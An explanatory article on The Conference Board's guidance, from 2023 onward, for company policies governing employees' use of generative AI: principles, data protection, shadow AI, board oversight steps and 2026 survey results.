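# The Conference Board's Guidance on Company Policies for Generative AI

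## The Conference Board and its publications on generative AI at work

The Conference Board is a non-profit business membership and research organisation based in New York. Industrialists founded it in 1916 as the National Industrial Conference Board, during bitter conflict between American employers and workers, and it took its present name in 1970. Many people outside business know it for its monthly index of US consumer confidence. Its members include about 2,000 companies and other organisations, among them most of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, The Conference Board began advising companies on how to govern their employees' use of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or code from patterns learned in training data.

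### How the organisation works

The Conference Board describes itself as non-partisan and holds 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities and similar bodies. Most of its revenue comes from selling services to the kind of company it advises. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, it took in $99.8 million, including $84.2 million for services and $8.4 million in contributions and grants. Conferences, briefings and executive councils brought in $78.2 million and cost $37.1 million to run. Research cost about as much, $37.4 million, but earned only $6.0 million, so in effect the meetings pay for the research. Services accounted for between 82 and 88 per cent of revenue in every year from 2015 to 2023, according to *Conference Board Inc*, a page in the database of non-profit tax filings run by the news organisation ProPublica.

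Business leaders also oversee the organisation as volunteer trustees, a role that The Conference Board's web page *Trustees* likens to that of a company's board of directors. Executives therefore govern the organisation, fund it, supply much of its information and read what it publishes. This gives its researchers good access to what large companies are doing. It may also give them little reason to press for rules that members would find burdensome, although the funding alone does not prove that they held back.

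The Conference Board divides its research among centres, each with its own staff, events and circle of executives. The Human Capital centre covers employment, for example, and the Marketing & Communications centre covers those two fields. Governance & Sustainability, which deals with boards of directors and corporate responsibility, was also known in 2023 as the ESG Center, for environmental, social and governance. The Committee for Economic Development, also a centre, works on public policy. The organisation reported no lobbying in its 2023 tax filing.

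The councils are smaller and more private. The Conference Board caps each one at 40 executives who hold similar jobs at different companies, vets the applicants and charges for seats. It runs more than 200 councils, and over 4,000 executives take part each year. Members choose the topics and meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The rule encourages candour, but when a council's discussion becomes a published article, outside readers cannot check which companies a statement came from.

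The Conference Board cannot require companies to follow its advice on AI. It issues no licences and does not penalise members that ignore the advice. The advice takes effect only if a company's leaders adopt it as internal policy, which the company can then enforce like any other workplace rule.

### Generative AI and the use policy

In May 2023, The Conference Board published its own definition of generative AI: algorithms that use what they learned from training data to produce something new, and that can take on tasks normally requiring human-like intelligence, such as solving problems and making decisions. Producing something new is mainly what distinguishes generative AI from the older AI that companies had used for decades. A bank's program for scoring loan applications, for example, also helps make decisions, but it only returns a score, and rules for chatbots need not cover programs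 like it.

A generative AI use policy is a company's internal set of rules on which generative AI tools staff may use, for what, with which data and with what checks. In such a policy a company normally settles:

- which tools it approves, and in particular whether staff may use a public tool (a service open to anyone, on the provider's consumer terms) or only a private environment (a service under the company's own contract and security controls, often in its cloud account);
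- which tasks staff may give the tool, so that drafting a meeting agenda might be fine and rejecting a job applicant might not;
- which data they may enter, with customer records, unpublished accounts and source code as the obvious candidates for a ban;
- who must check the output before anyone relies on it;
- when staff must tell a colleague, customer or supplier that they used AI;
- whom they must tell, and how quickly, if they enter the wrong data or send out a mistake.

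Each entry becomes one or more acceptable-use rules, each of which permits, limits or forbids a use. These rules are meant to follow from responsible-AI principles, which are general commitments. For example, the rule "Label every customer email that a chatbot drafted" could follow from the principle "We are transparent about AI." An employee can tell whether she has obeyed the rule, but with only the principle, she would have to guess whether to label an email that the chatbot merely shortened.

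### Why companies wanted policies in early 2023

Employers usually control workplace software because they buy it. The IT department tests a product and the lawyers read the contract before staff receive accounts. ChatGPT bypassed this process because anyone with a web browser could open an account. In May 2023, Paul Washington, who then led the ESG Center, told chief executives in The Conference Board's article *CEOs Can Provide Needed Perspective and Principles on AI* that the technology was "already in the hands of employees, creating risks to corporate data".

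The risk arises in ordinary work, such as when an employee pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot to get a summary. The text goes to the provider's servers under terms that the employee accepted but the employer may never have seen. Depending on those terms, the provider may keep the text or use it to train later models. The employer has no contract of its own with the provider and may well have no record that the text was shared. Washington worried that developers would gather large amounts of data and use it as they saw fit. He distinguished public chatbots from licensed versions, then still under development, that companies would be able to use with more confidence. In the spring of 2023, many employers therefore had no approved alternative to offer staff who already had access to a public chatbot.

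In early May 2023, members of The Conference Board's council for data and analytics executives compared how their companies were handling generative AI. The Conference Board reported that these large companies were already commonly restricting employees' access to public generative AI sites, to reduce the risk of staff sharing proprietary information there. In his account of the discussion, Dave Mihanovic, the council's programme director, did not name any company or say how many had restricted access. The restrictions he described were a precaution, and he did not report any leak.

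Existing confidentiality rules did not fully address the risks of generative AI. Most companies already forbade staff to pass confidential material to outsiders, and Washington wanted chief executives to remind employees of existing policies. But employees may not think of typing into a chat window as telling an outsider anything. Confidentiality rules also don't address unreliable answers, which the tools often produced in early 2023, so an employee could follow the rules and still send a customer an invented figure. The question affected more than technology firms. By August, Fortune's *How boards can make the most of stakeholder governance* (2023) opened by describing companies in all lines of business weighing what to do about ChatGPT and similar tools.

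### The publications in date order

Staff in different parts of the organisation wrote the guidance for the executives they served. Washington wrote for chief executives and Mihanovic for data leaders. Washington also wrote *AI In The Era Of ESG* for company directors, with Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown. It followed the Digital Trust Summit, held at Brown University in March 2023, and sets out nine steps for boards. About 75 people from business, government and universities attended the summit, and the conveners included The Conference Board, Mayer Brown, the stock exchange company Nasdaq and Bank of America. The nine steps are therefore partly a law firm's work, and law firms sell advice on the subjects the steps raise.

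The steps date from mid-June 2023. Mayer Brown published them itself in *AI In The Era Of ESG* (2023), dated 12 June. The Conference Board had also released them by 29 June, according to *The Conference Board Highlights Steps Boards Can Take* (2023), a notice from the Mutual Fund Directors Forum (MFDF), a body for directors of investment funds.

Two surveys followed that summer. The Conference Board ran the first, of marketers and communicators, with Ragan Communications, a publisher and training company for communications staff. The Conference Board announced the results in a press release, *Survey*. They were out by 15 August, when the trade magazine destinationCRM reported them in *Nearly 9 in 10 Marketers and Communicators Have Already Experimented with AI* (2023). The second polled US employees, mostly office workers, and included a question about whether their employer had an AI policy.

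The Conference Board published *AI regulations rising* (2023), a short response to the executive order on AI that the White House announced at the end of October 2023. More than two years later, it published *From Principles to Practice*, a research report on how large companies govern AI.

| Date | Title | Author | Type | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | *CEOs Can Provide Needed Perspective and Principles on AI* | Paul Washington, The Conference Board | Article | Chief executives |
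| 30 May 2023 | *Generative AI: The View from Data & Analytics Leaders* | Dave Mihanovic, The Conference Board | Article | Data leaders and other senior executives |
| 12 June 2023 | *AI in the Era of ESG: Nine Steps Boards Can Take Now* | Shelton Leipzig and Washington | Recommendations | Company directors |
| By 15 August 2023 | *AI in Marketing & Communications* | Denise Dahlhoff, The Conference Board | Survey report | Marketing and communications staff |
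| 13 September 2023 | *Majority of US Workers Are Already Using Generative AI Tools* | No named author, The Conference Board | Press release on a survey | Employers and the press |
| 1 November 2023 | *AI regulations rising* | No named author, The Conference Board | Guide and reference note | Businesses and their boards |
| 22 April 2026 | *From Principles to Practice: Governing AI in the Corporation* | Andrew Jones, The Conference Board | Research report | Corporate governance leaders |

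The Conference Board has published much more on AI than the table lists, including some work about particular kinds of work. One such report, *AI Content Creation Tools Provoke Excitement, Promise Disruption* (2023), came out the day after Washington's article.

### What the public can read

Anyone can read most of the 2023 guidance in full. The two May articles and the regulation note are on The Conference Board's website, and the magazine *Corporate Board Member* carries the complete nine steps. The press releases for both surveys are also public and include the main percentages.

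The Conference Board shows the public only a one-paragraph summary of the 2026 report and asks readers to sign in or create an account for the rest. It is unclear from this request whether a free account is enough or the reader's employer must be a member. The same request appears on the two May 2023 articles even though their text is on the page, so it does not reliably indicate which publications are restricted.

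The Conference Board's AI briefings are closed to non-members. On 27 June 2023 it held an hour-long online briefing, *The Governance of AI*, for members of its Governance & Sustainability Center, at no extra fee and under the Chatham House Rule. The speakers included Shelton Leipzig and Alonzo Barber, an associate general counsel at Microsoft, which was itself selling generative AI to businesses. The advertised programme included what directors should learn and ask about AI, and the management structures that might help a company handle it. In April 2024 The Conference Board offered members another briefing, given by Mayer Brown, on AI law, litigation and protecting a firm's data. The materials are available only to members who sign in. Members may well have received more detailed advice in these sessions than the public articles contain.

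The open publications listed here contain no model policy for a company to copy, and none turned up elsewhere in The Conference Board's public material. The regulation note ends with a list of further guidance, but it includes only the nine steps, an item on AI and cybersecurity, and the organisation's general collection of AI research.

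## Rules and principles for employees' use

Companies that wanted written rules in 2023 had no model policy to copy, so they had to develop the rules from more general advice. The obvious starting point was Paul Washington's article for chief executives, which The Conference Board published on 16 May 2023. It sets out five responsible-AI principles: trust, inclusivity, data protection, transparency and accountability. Washington offered them as material for a chief executive's message to staff, which he expected each company to adapt to its own business and culture. He drafted almost no acceptable-use rules. He wrote that practical questions would soon follow and suggested leaving them to a team of leaders from several departments.

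### Trust, inclusivity, transparency and accountability

Washington put trust first. He thought generative AI could undermine the trust of customers, staff and regulators by replacing a human voice with an automatic one and by letting developers gather data and use it as they liked. He wanted companies to review any use of generative AI for accuracy and reliability, which guards against invented or mistaken output but doesn't directly address either problem. A company could turn that into a rule such as "Before you send anyone a figure, quotation or legal statement from a chatbot, confirm it in another source." Most companies couldn't review "any use", which would include minor tasks such as rewording a lunch invitation, so the policy has to specify which outputs need checking.

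The inclusivity principle concerns bias, which Washington traced to both the algorithms and the data they draw on. He asked companies to review both the tools and their output. Both reviews matter because an employee can rarely see bias in a single answer. A manager who asks a chatbot to rank ten job applicants cannot tell from that one ranking whether the same CV would have placed higher under a different name. The rule therefore has to place more responsibility on the company than on the individual employee. For example, it could forbid managers to rank applicants with a chatbot until the human resources department has tested the chatbot on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

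Washington wanted companies to acknowledge in plain language how they use AI, and to ask their content suppliers to do the same. This keeps readers from being misled about who wrote something, and keeps the company from unknowingly publishing an agency's AI-generated images. A company's rules could require agencies to declare such images on delivery. But a company can only disclose the AI use it knows about. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that many employees conceal their use. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 57 per cent hid it and presented AI-generated work as their own. A company that wants to be open with customers probably needs a rule that employees first tell their colleagues when they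 use AI.

Accountability means that people remain responsible for what they do with the tool, so "the chatbot wrote it" is no defence. Washington asked companies to use AI carefully, ethically and lawfully, to correct misuse and errors, and to have procedures for reporting breaches inside and outside the company. The request for reporting procedures is closer to a usable rule than most of the article, because a company can set them up. For internal reporting, the rule could be "If you enter restricted data into a public tool, tell the security team the same day." Washington gave no deadline or contact, and did not address whether staff who report their own breaches should face discipline, which may well determine whether they report anything.

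### Data protection

Washington used "data protection" to cover data security, privacy and intellectual property. He called them a "trifecta" and warned chief executives that security alone was not enough, because AI also threatened the other two.

Data security means keeping outsiders from reading, altering or destroying a company's information. Privacy concerns whether the company uses people's details only in ways that they or the law allow. Intellectual property covers what the company owns, such as designs, code and trade secrets. Large companies often assign these concerns to different departments, but pasting text into a chatbot can raise all three at once, and a tool that is safe in one respect may not be in another. A manager who enters a colleague's medical notes into a chatbot with excellent security can violate the colleague's privacy even if no hacker ever sees them. An engineer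 who enters an unpatented design reveals nothing personal but may weaken the company's claim to it as a trade secret, because the law generally protects only secrets that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep.

Washington expected companies to use licensed tools with more confidence than public ones, but he did not explain what makes a licence safer. The difference is mainly the contract, because the same model can serve both. A company that buys a licence can seek terms on whether the provider may train on its text, how long the provider keeps it and who may read it. A private environment usually also records who entered what.

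A product's name is a poor guide to its safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks* reports that staff use ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot through personal accounts at work. All three also come in business versions, so "Use Copilot only when signed in with your work account" is a better rule than "Copilot is approved."

A provider's terms can affect whether a court treats exchanges with a chatbot as confidential. In early 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not have attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Federal Court Rules Communications with an AI Model About Legal Strategy*, one reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy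 at the time let it collect users' data and disclose it to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Rakoff added that even if some of the information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

A licence may not fully solve this problem. *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that the court's reasoning extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. The ruling came from one judge and concerns privilege, a narrow doctrine, so it does not settle whether text in a chatbot is confidential for other purposes. But it gives companies a reason to read the terms before staff enter legal advice.

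Washington summed up data protection for staff as "if in doubt, don't download". Taken literally, the slogan misses the main way data leaks, which is through what staff type, paste or upload. Downloading has its own risks, such as a fake chatbot app that carries malware, but someone using ChatGPT in a browser could follow the slogan and still hand over a confidential document. Washington may have meant "don't use the tool at all", and his reminder about existing policies would cover some of the gap, but an employee who sees only the slogan would have to guess what he meant.

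More recent monitoring data support this. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws partly on data loss prevention software, which monitors for sensitive material leaving company devices. Employees submitted source code to outside generative AI tools more often than any other type of data, ahead of images and other structured data. In 3.2 per cent of the policy violations that the software detected, staff had uploaded research or technical documents. These are intellectual property problems as much as security problems, which supports Washington's decision to treat the subjects together, although his slogan doesn't explain how the material gets out.

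A better rule came from the same organisation within a month. In The Conference Board's *The Communications Industry Will Be Slow to Embrace AI* (2023), a senior fellow at its Marketing & Communications Center described two personal habits: never putting confidential or proprietary information into ChatGPT, and never taking its output at face value. The fellow was arguing for more use of AI, and used ChatGPT to find counter-arguments, condense articles and suggest headlines. The first habit covers input and the second covers output, and neither depends on the employee feeling doubt, though someone still has to define "confidential".

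### What data executives said they were doing

The data and analytics executives who discussed generative AI in early May 2023 were dealing with access and equipment more than principles. The Conference Board's *Generative AI*, Dave Mihanovic's account of their discussion, lists five common actions. One was restricting access to public sites, though Mihanovic did not specify whether that meant a complete block, a warning page or exceptions for some teams.

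Members were also building private environments in their companies' cloud accounts. He cited several "sandboxes" in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A sandbox is an isolated space where a team can try software without touching the company's live systems. The company closes off access to public AI tools and provides access that it controls instead. In May 2023, though, these environments were for teams to experiment and learn, so an office worker who needed to summarise a report would not necessarily have had access to one.

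The other three actions were organisational. Companies were deciding who should lead oversight. Some gave the role to a mixed team and others to a single department, depending on the company's structure and geographic reach. Executives were learning, and teaching their colleagues, what the tools could do, where they failed and how they might develop. Companies were also running experiments to find out where the tools had value. Members said the experiments confirmed that generative AI could streamline existing work and that people still needed to be involved.

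Mihanovic's list records what members reported doing about five months after ChatGPT's release. A reader can take it as a fair picture of what cautious large companies were trying, but it does not show that any of these measures worked. He gave no comparison with firms that left access open, and no figures for leaks prevented or hours saved.

Later evidence on education is mixed. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 63 per cent of employees with AI training reported using AI inappropriately or complacently, compared with 46 per cent of those without. These figures include people who did so only rarely, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to check and question the output most of the time (53 per cent compared with 40). Training may make people both more careful with answers and more confident about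 bending the rules, or confident people may be more likely to seek out training. In either case, training does not replace a clear rule about what employees may enter into AI tools.

### The risks that marketing staff named

Neither article reports what ordinary employees said worried them. A survey that The Conference Board conducted with Ragan Communications and released in August 2023 comes closer, but it covered only 287 people in marketing and communications. In the survey, 68 per cent of the marketers and 60 per cent of the communicators were already using AI at least sometimes in their daily work.

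In a survey conducted on 1–23 June and reported in MediaPost's *AI Aggravation*, marketers worried most about inaccuracy and misinformation (68 per cent), followed by legal uncertainty (62 per cent), data security and privacy (57 per cent), and damage to reputation or trust (49 per cent). Ragan Communications' *This is what worries communicators, marketers most about AI* links the legal worry to the lawsuits that artists and writers were then bringing against AI companies, which left it unclear whether a business could get into trouble for using AI output. Washington's article addresses this only in its general call to obey the law. His point about intellectual property is about protecting the company's own, but a use policy also has to deal with other people's.

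Fewer respondents (38 per cent of marketers and 46 per cent of communicators) worried about giving away proprietary knowledge, although the data executives had acted on this risk first. The gap is understandable, because a marketer who publishes an invented statistic hears about it quickly, while nobody may ever notice a product plan pasted into an AI tool. MediaPost's list of concerns does not include bias, so the results do not show whether staff shared Washington's interest in inclusivity.

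The numbers are also evidence against any rule that depends on employees' doubts. If 68 per cent of marketers used AI at least sometimes and 57 per cent worried about data security and privacy, at least a quarter must have used it despite their worries, perhaps quite reasonably, by keeping to harmless tasks. Ragan Communications reported that junior and mid-level staff were generally both more likely to use AI and more worried about it.

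The survey recorded worries rather than incidents, but later evidence supports the worry about accuracy. According to the University of Melbourne, 66 per cent of employees in the 2025 study had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes at work because of AI.

### An illustration: summarising a confidential contract

Suppose an account manager at a packaging company has a call with a customer in an hour and wants a chatbot to summarize the customer's forty-page supply contract in one page. The contract contains prices, the names and phone numbers of the customer's staff, and a clause that forbids either side from disclosing the terms.

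| Question | What Washington's principles decide | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| May she paste the contract into a public tool? | No. Existing confidentiality policies apply, and the contract raises all three data protection concerns. | Which classes of data the ban covers, and whether removing names and prices lifts it |
| May she use a licensed tool? | Probably, since licensed tools deserve more confidence. | Which tools it approves, and for which classes of data |
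| How long may the text stay there? | Nothing | When the provider and the company must delete the contract and the summary |
| May she rely on the summary? | Only after a review for accuracy | Who signs it off, and whether that person must read the contract itself |
| Must she tell the customer? | The company should be open about its use of AI in general. | Whether a summary for internal use calls for any notice |
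| What if she has already pasted it? | The company should take corrective action and report the breach. | Whom she tells, how fast, and who contacts the customer |

A manager who knew the principles would keep the contract out of a public chatbot, which is the most important thing to get right. The principles are much less help with what she should do instead. Even a private environment may not be enough. Somebody has to read the customer's confidentiality clause, which might forbid the company to share the text with any outside supplier, including the firm that hosts the environment. If the file also contains comments from the company's lawyers, the *Heppner* ruling is another reason to ask the legal department first.

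A usable rule for this case might be: "You may summarise customer contracts only in the company's private environment, and only if the legal department has cleared that customer's confidentiality clause. Delete the upload the same day. Check any price, date or termination right in the summary against the contract before you act on it." Washington's article supports every part of this rule but doesn't give any of the specifics.

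### Blocking tools and the use of personal accounts

If an employer blocks chatbots on its network and offers no alternative, an account manager can still photograph documents with her phone and upload them from her own account. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, an article from the risk-management company DNV, raises this objection to what it calls the "just say no" strategy. It argues that these employees mean no harm but are under pressure to work faster, and that a screenshot is enough to leak confidential information.

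Surveys strongly suggest that unapproved use, which the security industry calls "shadow AI", is widespread. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, almost half of employees admitted to breaking company AI policies and to uploading sensitive material, such as financial or customer information, to public tools. Fortune (2025) reported a study by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which workers at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. The 90 per cent figure counts companies, so it does not show what share of workers used personal accounts.

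Estimates of employees' unsanctioned AI use vary widely with the question asked. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76 per cent of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 had used AI tools they found themselves for work. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that Lenovo's 2026 survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations found between a fifth and a third working with AI outside the IT department's control. Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, found in *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* that 71 per cent of UK employees had used unapproved consumer tools at work.

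Monitoring software doesn't rely on people to remember and disclose what they did. Verizon found that 67 per cent of people who used AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices rose from 15 to 45 per cent. The press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), treats the 45 per cent as unapproved use, but the figure in the report includes authorised use. The software also misses personal phones, which employees would be most likely to turn to if their company blocked AI services.

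There is also some evidence of harm. According to TechCentral.ie, IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and found that the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI had more than doubled in a year to 43 per cent. Because the study covered only organisations that had been breached, this percentage does not apply to companies in general.

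This evidence does not show that blocking causes the problem. Showing that would require comparing companies that blocked public tools with similar ones that did not, and these studies mostly recorded what workers said they used. Many of the workers may not have faced a block. In the survey that HCAMag reported, 52 per cent got no AI tools from their employer, or only free public ones. The evidence fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that people who want a chatbot find their own when their employer does not provide one.

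Companies can answer this objection by giving employees an approved tool. The data executives were already moving that way in May 2023 by pairing restrictions with private environments, and an approved tool would let the account manager get her summary without breaking a rule. But the tool has to be good enough. In a US survey that the Journal of Accountancy reported, 52 per cent of employees had approved AI tools from their employer, and only 33 per cent said those tools fully met their needs. If the company's own environment cannot handle a forty-page file, or access takes a week to arrange, the public chatbot will remain the easier choice for someone with a call in an hour.

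## What managers and boards are advised to do

Washington's principles left companies to work out the specifics, such as how soon the account manager must delete the contract. In his May 2023 article for The Conference Board, Washington suggested that chief executives first announce the principles and then appoint a team of leaders from several departments to answer practical questions. A month later, he and Dominique Shelton Leipzig added nine steps for boards of directors.

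### The cross-functional team

Washington wanted the team to include at least strategy, legal, human resources and technology, and to give "ongoing, authoritative guidance" as the tools and the law changed. No single department could handle the packaging company's contract alone. The technology department can tell whether the private environment is secure, but the lawyers have to check that the customer's confidentiality clause allows the company to use it. Human resources has to train the account manager and decide what happens if she breaks the rule. Strategy has to judge whether faster summaries are worth the cost of the tool.

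The guidance also has to be authoritative because employees who hear "yes" from one department and "ask first" from another will probably follow the "yes". Washington did not say who should chair the team, how fast it should answer, or who decides when its members disagree. His minimum list also omits the business units whose staff use the tools, though those staff are the most likely to notice an unworkable rule.

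Some companies already had such a group. Fortune (2023) reported that a governance group at Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, had worked on AI principles for years. Juniper published its principles after investors asked why it had kept them private, and its AI meetings became more frequent. The chief technology officer was responsible for AI, but the chief executive remained accountable for it. This fits the maxim "Responsibility can be delegated, but accountability cannot," which The Conference Board applied to boards in *How CEOs and Boards Can Enhance Digital Trust*, a list of ten steps from the Digital Trust Summit in March 2023.

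### Nine steps for boards

Directors don't run the company, so they would not normally write an acceptable-use rule themselves. Washington and Shelton Leipzig, of Mayer Brown, mostly list steps that directors should ask managers for.

| Function | Steps |
|---|---|
| Understanding the technology | 1. Try AI tools first-hand. 2. Get an overview from management of how AI affects the business, then regular updates. |
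| Risk and opportunity | 3. Include AI in enterprise risk management. 4. Track business opportunities from AI as systematically as risks. |
| Controls and resources | 5. Expect controls on AI to change. 6. Check that management has enough resources and coordinates its departments. |
| Board structure | 7. Decide how the board itself will handle AI. |
| Public policy and stakeholders | 8. Take part in developing public policy. 9. Balance the interests of everyone the company affects. |

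The Conference Board's guidance recommended that management let directors use generative AI tools in a controlled setting, and repeat this as the tools evolved. A director who has seen a chatbot invent a source is better able to ask how the company checks the chatbot's output. Updates to directors should cover what the company buys and sells, how its staff work, and its dealings with government and the public. The guidance cited a survey of 600 US executives in which only half thought their board had a good understanding of how digital technology was changing the business.

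Enterprise risk management is a company's process for identifying, ranking and handling all its major risks together. Typically, managers list the risks, rate each one by likelihood and potential damage, and plot the ratings on a heat map. They assign each serious risk to a named executive, who reports on it regularly. At the packaging company, one listed risk might be "staff disclose customer contracts through public AI tools", assigned to the head of the legal department. The acceptable-use rule on contracts would be one of the controls on that risk, and someone would have to report whether it worked.

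Washington and Shelton Leipzig wanted this process to cover predictive AI as well as generative AI, because many of the legal and ethical problems are the same. They also added antitrust to the three parts of data protection and suggested "knowledge protection" as a better name for the group. They didn't explain the addition, but competitors who feed their prices into the same AI tool could plausibly get into trouble with competition authorities.

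A list of risks mostly gives managers reasons to say no. The authors therefore proposed "Enterprise Opportunity Management", in which a company would find, evaluate and report on opportunities throughout the year, because annual planning may be too slow. They described the idea in only two sentences, so a company would have to design the process itself.

The fifth step is the most useful for a company writing a use policy. A control is anything that prevents or catches a mistake, such as a blocked website or a required approval. The authors expected controls to change with the technology, the company's uses of it, regulation and industry practice. In early 2023, for example, a company might block public chatbots. Once it has a private environment, it needs rules about which data staff may enter there, and it needs to review those rules if the supplier later lets the tool read employees' email.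 The nine steps do not specify how often to review controls or what should prompt a review. A company could review its policy every six months and whenever a supplier adds a major feature.

The audit and risk committees of many boards already meet often in private with the heads of technology and information security to ask whether they have the resources they need. The guidance advised boards to ask the same about generative AI, and to ask how management keeps its departments consistent. It suggested the groups that companies had set up for sustainability as a model.

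Boards could start with one detailed session on AI and then have management cover the subject in existing reports. Washington and Shelton Leipzig noted that the full board traditionally leads on strategy. Only 15 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, had a technology or science committee, and 2 per cent had a strategy or planning committee. Washington and Shelton Leipzig suggested that a few directors could follow AI as an alternative to forming a new committee.

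The last two steps are the furthest from daily work. The guidance encourages companies to help governments develop AI rules. Their involvement may make the rules more workable, but it also lets companies influence the limits on their own conduct. The guidance also asks boards to treat consumers as more than a source of data and employees as more than a resource for bots to replace, and to consider AI's social and environmental effects, such as data centres' energy use. It gives no method for resolving conflicts between these groups, for example when a tool saves money mainly by eliminating jobs.

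### The November 2023 note on regulation

In its note on the White House's executive order, The Conference Board (2023) advised businesses and boards to follow their lawyers' guidance constantly as they deployed AI. It expected regulations to come after deployment and authorities to enforce them. It also thought companies might want to express their views as federal agencies carried out the order.

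The note also recommended principles of transparency, honesty, integrity and privacy around data, which should "set boundaries but not limit creativity". This list overlaps with Washington's five principles but omits inclusivity and accountability. The note gives no example of such a boundary. One might be a rule that lets staff brainstorm freely with public information but bars them from entering customer records into the tool.

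The note described the order as having "teeth" that would get sharper, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The advice to stay close to lawyers has held up better, because companies now face more varied rules. Andrew Jones, a principal researcher at The Conference Board, described a "patchwork" in its May 2026 podcast *AI Is Scaling Fast*. He said companies had to deal with the European Union's AI Act, differing state laws and several US agencies, with no comprehensive federal law. He thought complying everywhere at once might even be impossible.

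### What companies reported in 2026

Jones also wrote *From Principles to Practice*, the April 2026 report on companies' progress. According to The Conference Board, he surveyed 130 leaders in corporate governance, sustainability and citizenship (which includes philanthropy and community work) and drew on discussions held under the Chatham House Rule. A Conference Board post in the feed of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance put this report's title above a summary of a different survey, of 70 citizenship leaders, so the two samples are easy to confuse.

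Since the full report requires a sign-in, outside readers mostly depend on the podcast, on the press release, The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), and on Morrison's *AI Governance*, a summary for the Society for Corporate Governance. Washington now heads that society. The main results line up fairly well with the advice of 2023:

| Advice in 2023 | What respondents reported in 2026 |
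|---|---|
| Set company-wide principles | 63% had principles or a framework |
| Turn principles into practice | 53% used internal governance or risk frameworks, 53% employee training and 44% system design |
| Coordinate across departments | 52% had an AI council or equivalent, 29% coordinated in a decentralised way, 7% did so within functions and 12% had no formal coordination |
| Include AI in enterprise risk management | About 70% had AI in their risk inventory or heat map |
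| Make sure the board understands AI | 23% rated their board's AI literacy as high, 51% as moderate and 25% as low or absent |
| Prepare for regulation | 9% felt very prepared and 58% somewhat prepared, 28% were in the early stages and 5% were not prepared |

These people described their own employers, and the public material mentions no check on their answers. A governance leader can reliably report whether an AI council exists, but may not know whether the training changed what anyone types into a chatbot. The sample is also small. Even if Jones had picked the 130 at random, the true share with an AI council could be from about 43 to 61 per cent.

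It is also unclear whether the 53 per cent for training is a share of all the companies or only of those with principles. In the second case, only about a third of the whole sample applied principles through training.

No figure is given for how many companies have a detailed use policy. In the podcast, Steve Odland, The Conference Board's chief executive, asked Jones whether companies were producing handbooks of dos and don'ts for staff. Jones replied that governance differed between companies, then discussed steering groups. The 63 per cent figure therefore can't be used as the share of companies with acceptable-use rules.

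#### AI councils

An AI council is a company-wide committee that coordinates decisions about AI. It is essentially the team that Washington proposed. According to The Conference Board, its members typically come from IT, legal and compliance, human resources and the business units, so it includes the people missing from Washington's minimum membership. A technology or information executive usually chairs the council, and some companies have created the post of chief AI officer. At some companies, the chief legal officer or the head of ethics and privacy chairs it instead.

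Jones described the work as governing AI through its whole life: what the company builds or buys, what data it uses, what the risks are and who approves it. He also asked whether human resources should be responsible for a tool aimed at staff and the product team for a customer chatbot, which a council has to settle early. The survey shows how many companies have a council but not whether those companies have fewer leaks or better rules, so the 29 per cent with decentralised coordination may be doing just as well.

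#### Risks and outside frameworks

Respondents ranked cybersecurity and data breaches well ahead of every other AI risk. In the figures The Conference Board released, 58 per cent named this among the most significant risks for their company, followed by privacy and data protection (33 per cent), operational and implementation problems (28 per cent) and legal liability (27 per cent). The last two differ by about one respondent, so their order is not meaningful. Workforce and environmental risks ranked much lower, as Morrison noted, even though 75 per cent of respondents expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. Respondents were ranking threats to their own company, so they may not have counted risks to employees or the public. The ninth step had asked boards to look beyond the company in these areas.

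Seventy per cent of the companies also aligned their governance with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fifty-three per cent used the EU AI Act, which is binding on the companies it covers, and 51 per cent used emerging US state rules. A company can say it is aligned with a voluntary framework after adopting only parts of it, which would help explain why so few felt very prepared for regulation.

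#### Boards

Boards still most often assigned AI to their audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts and internal controls. Morrison reported a shift towards technology committees since 2023 and took it as a sign that boards see AI as a strategic matter as well as a risk. If so, boards are moving towards the seventh step. A committee that spends most of its time on accounts and compliance is more likely to ask about the risks of AI than about the opportunities the company is missing.

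Figures from public filings are much lower than the survey suggests. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, reviewed the disclosures of more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, about 8 per cent, described any board-level oversight of AI (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Some boards surely oversee AI without disclosing it, and the review included many smaller companies, but the low figure is still a good reason not to treat Jones's respondents as typical of American business.

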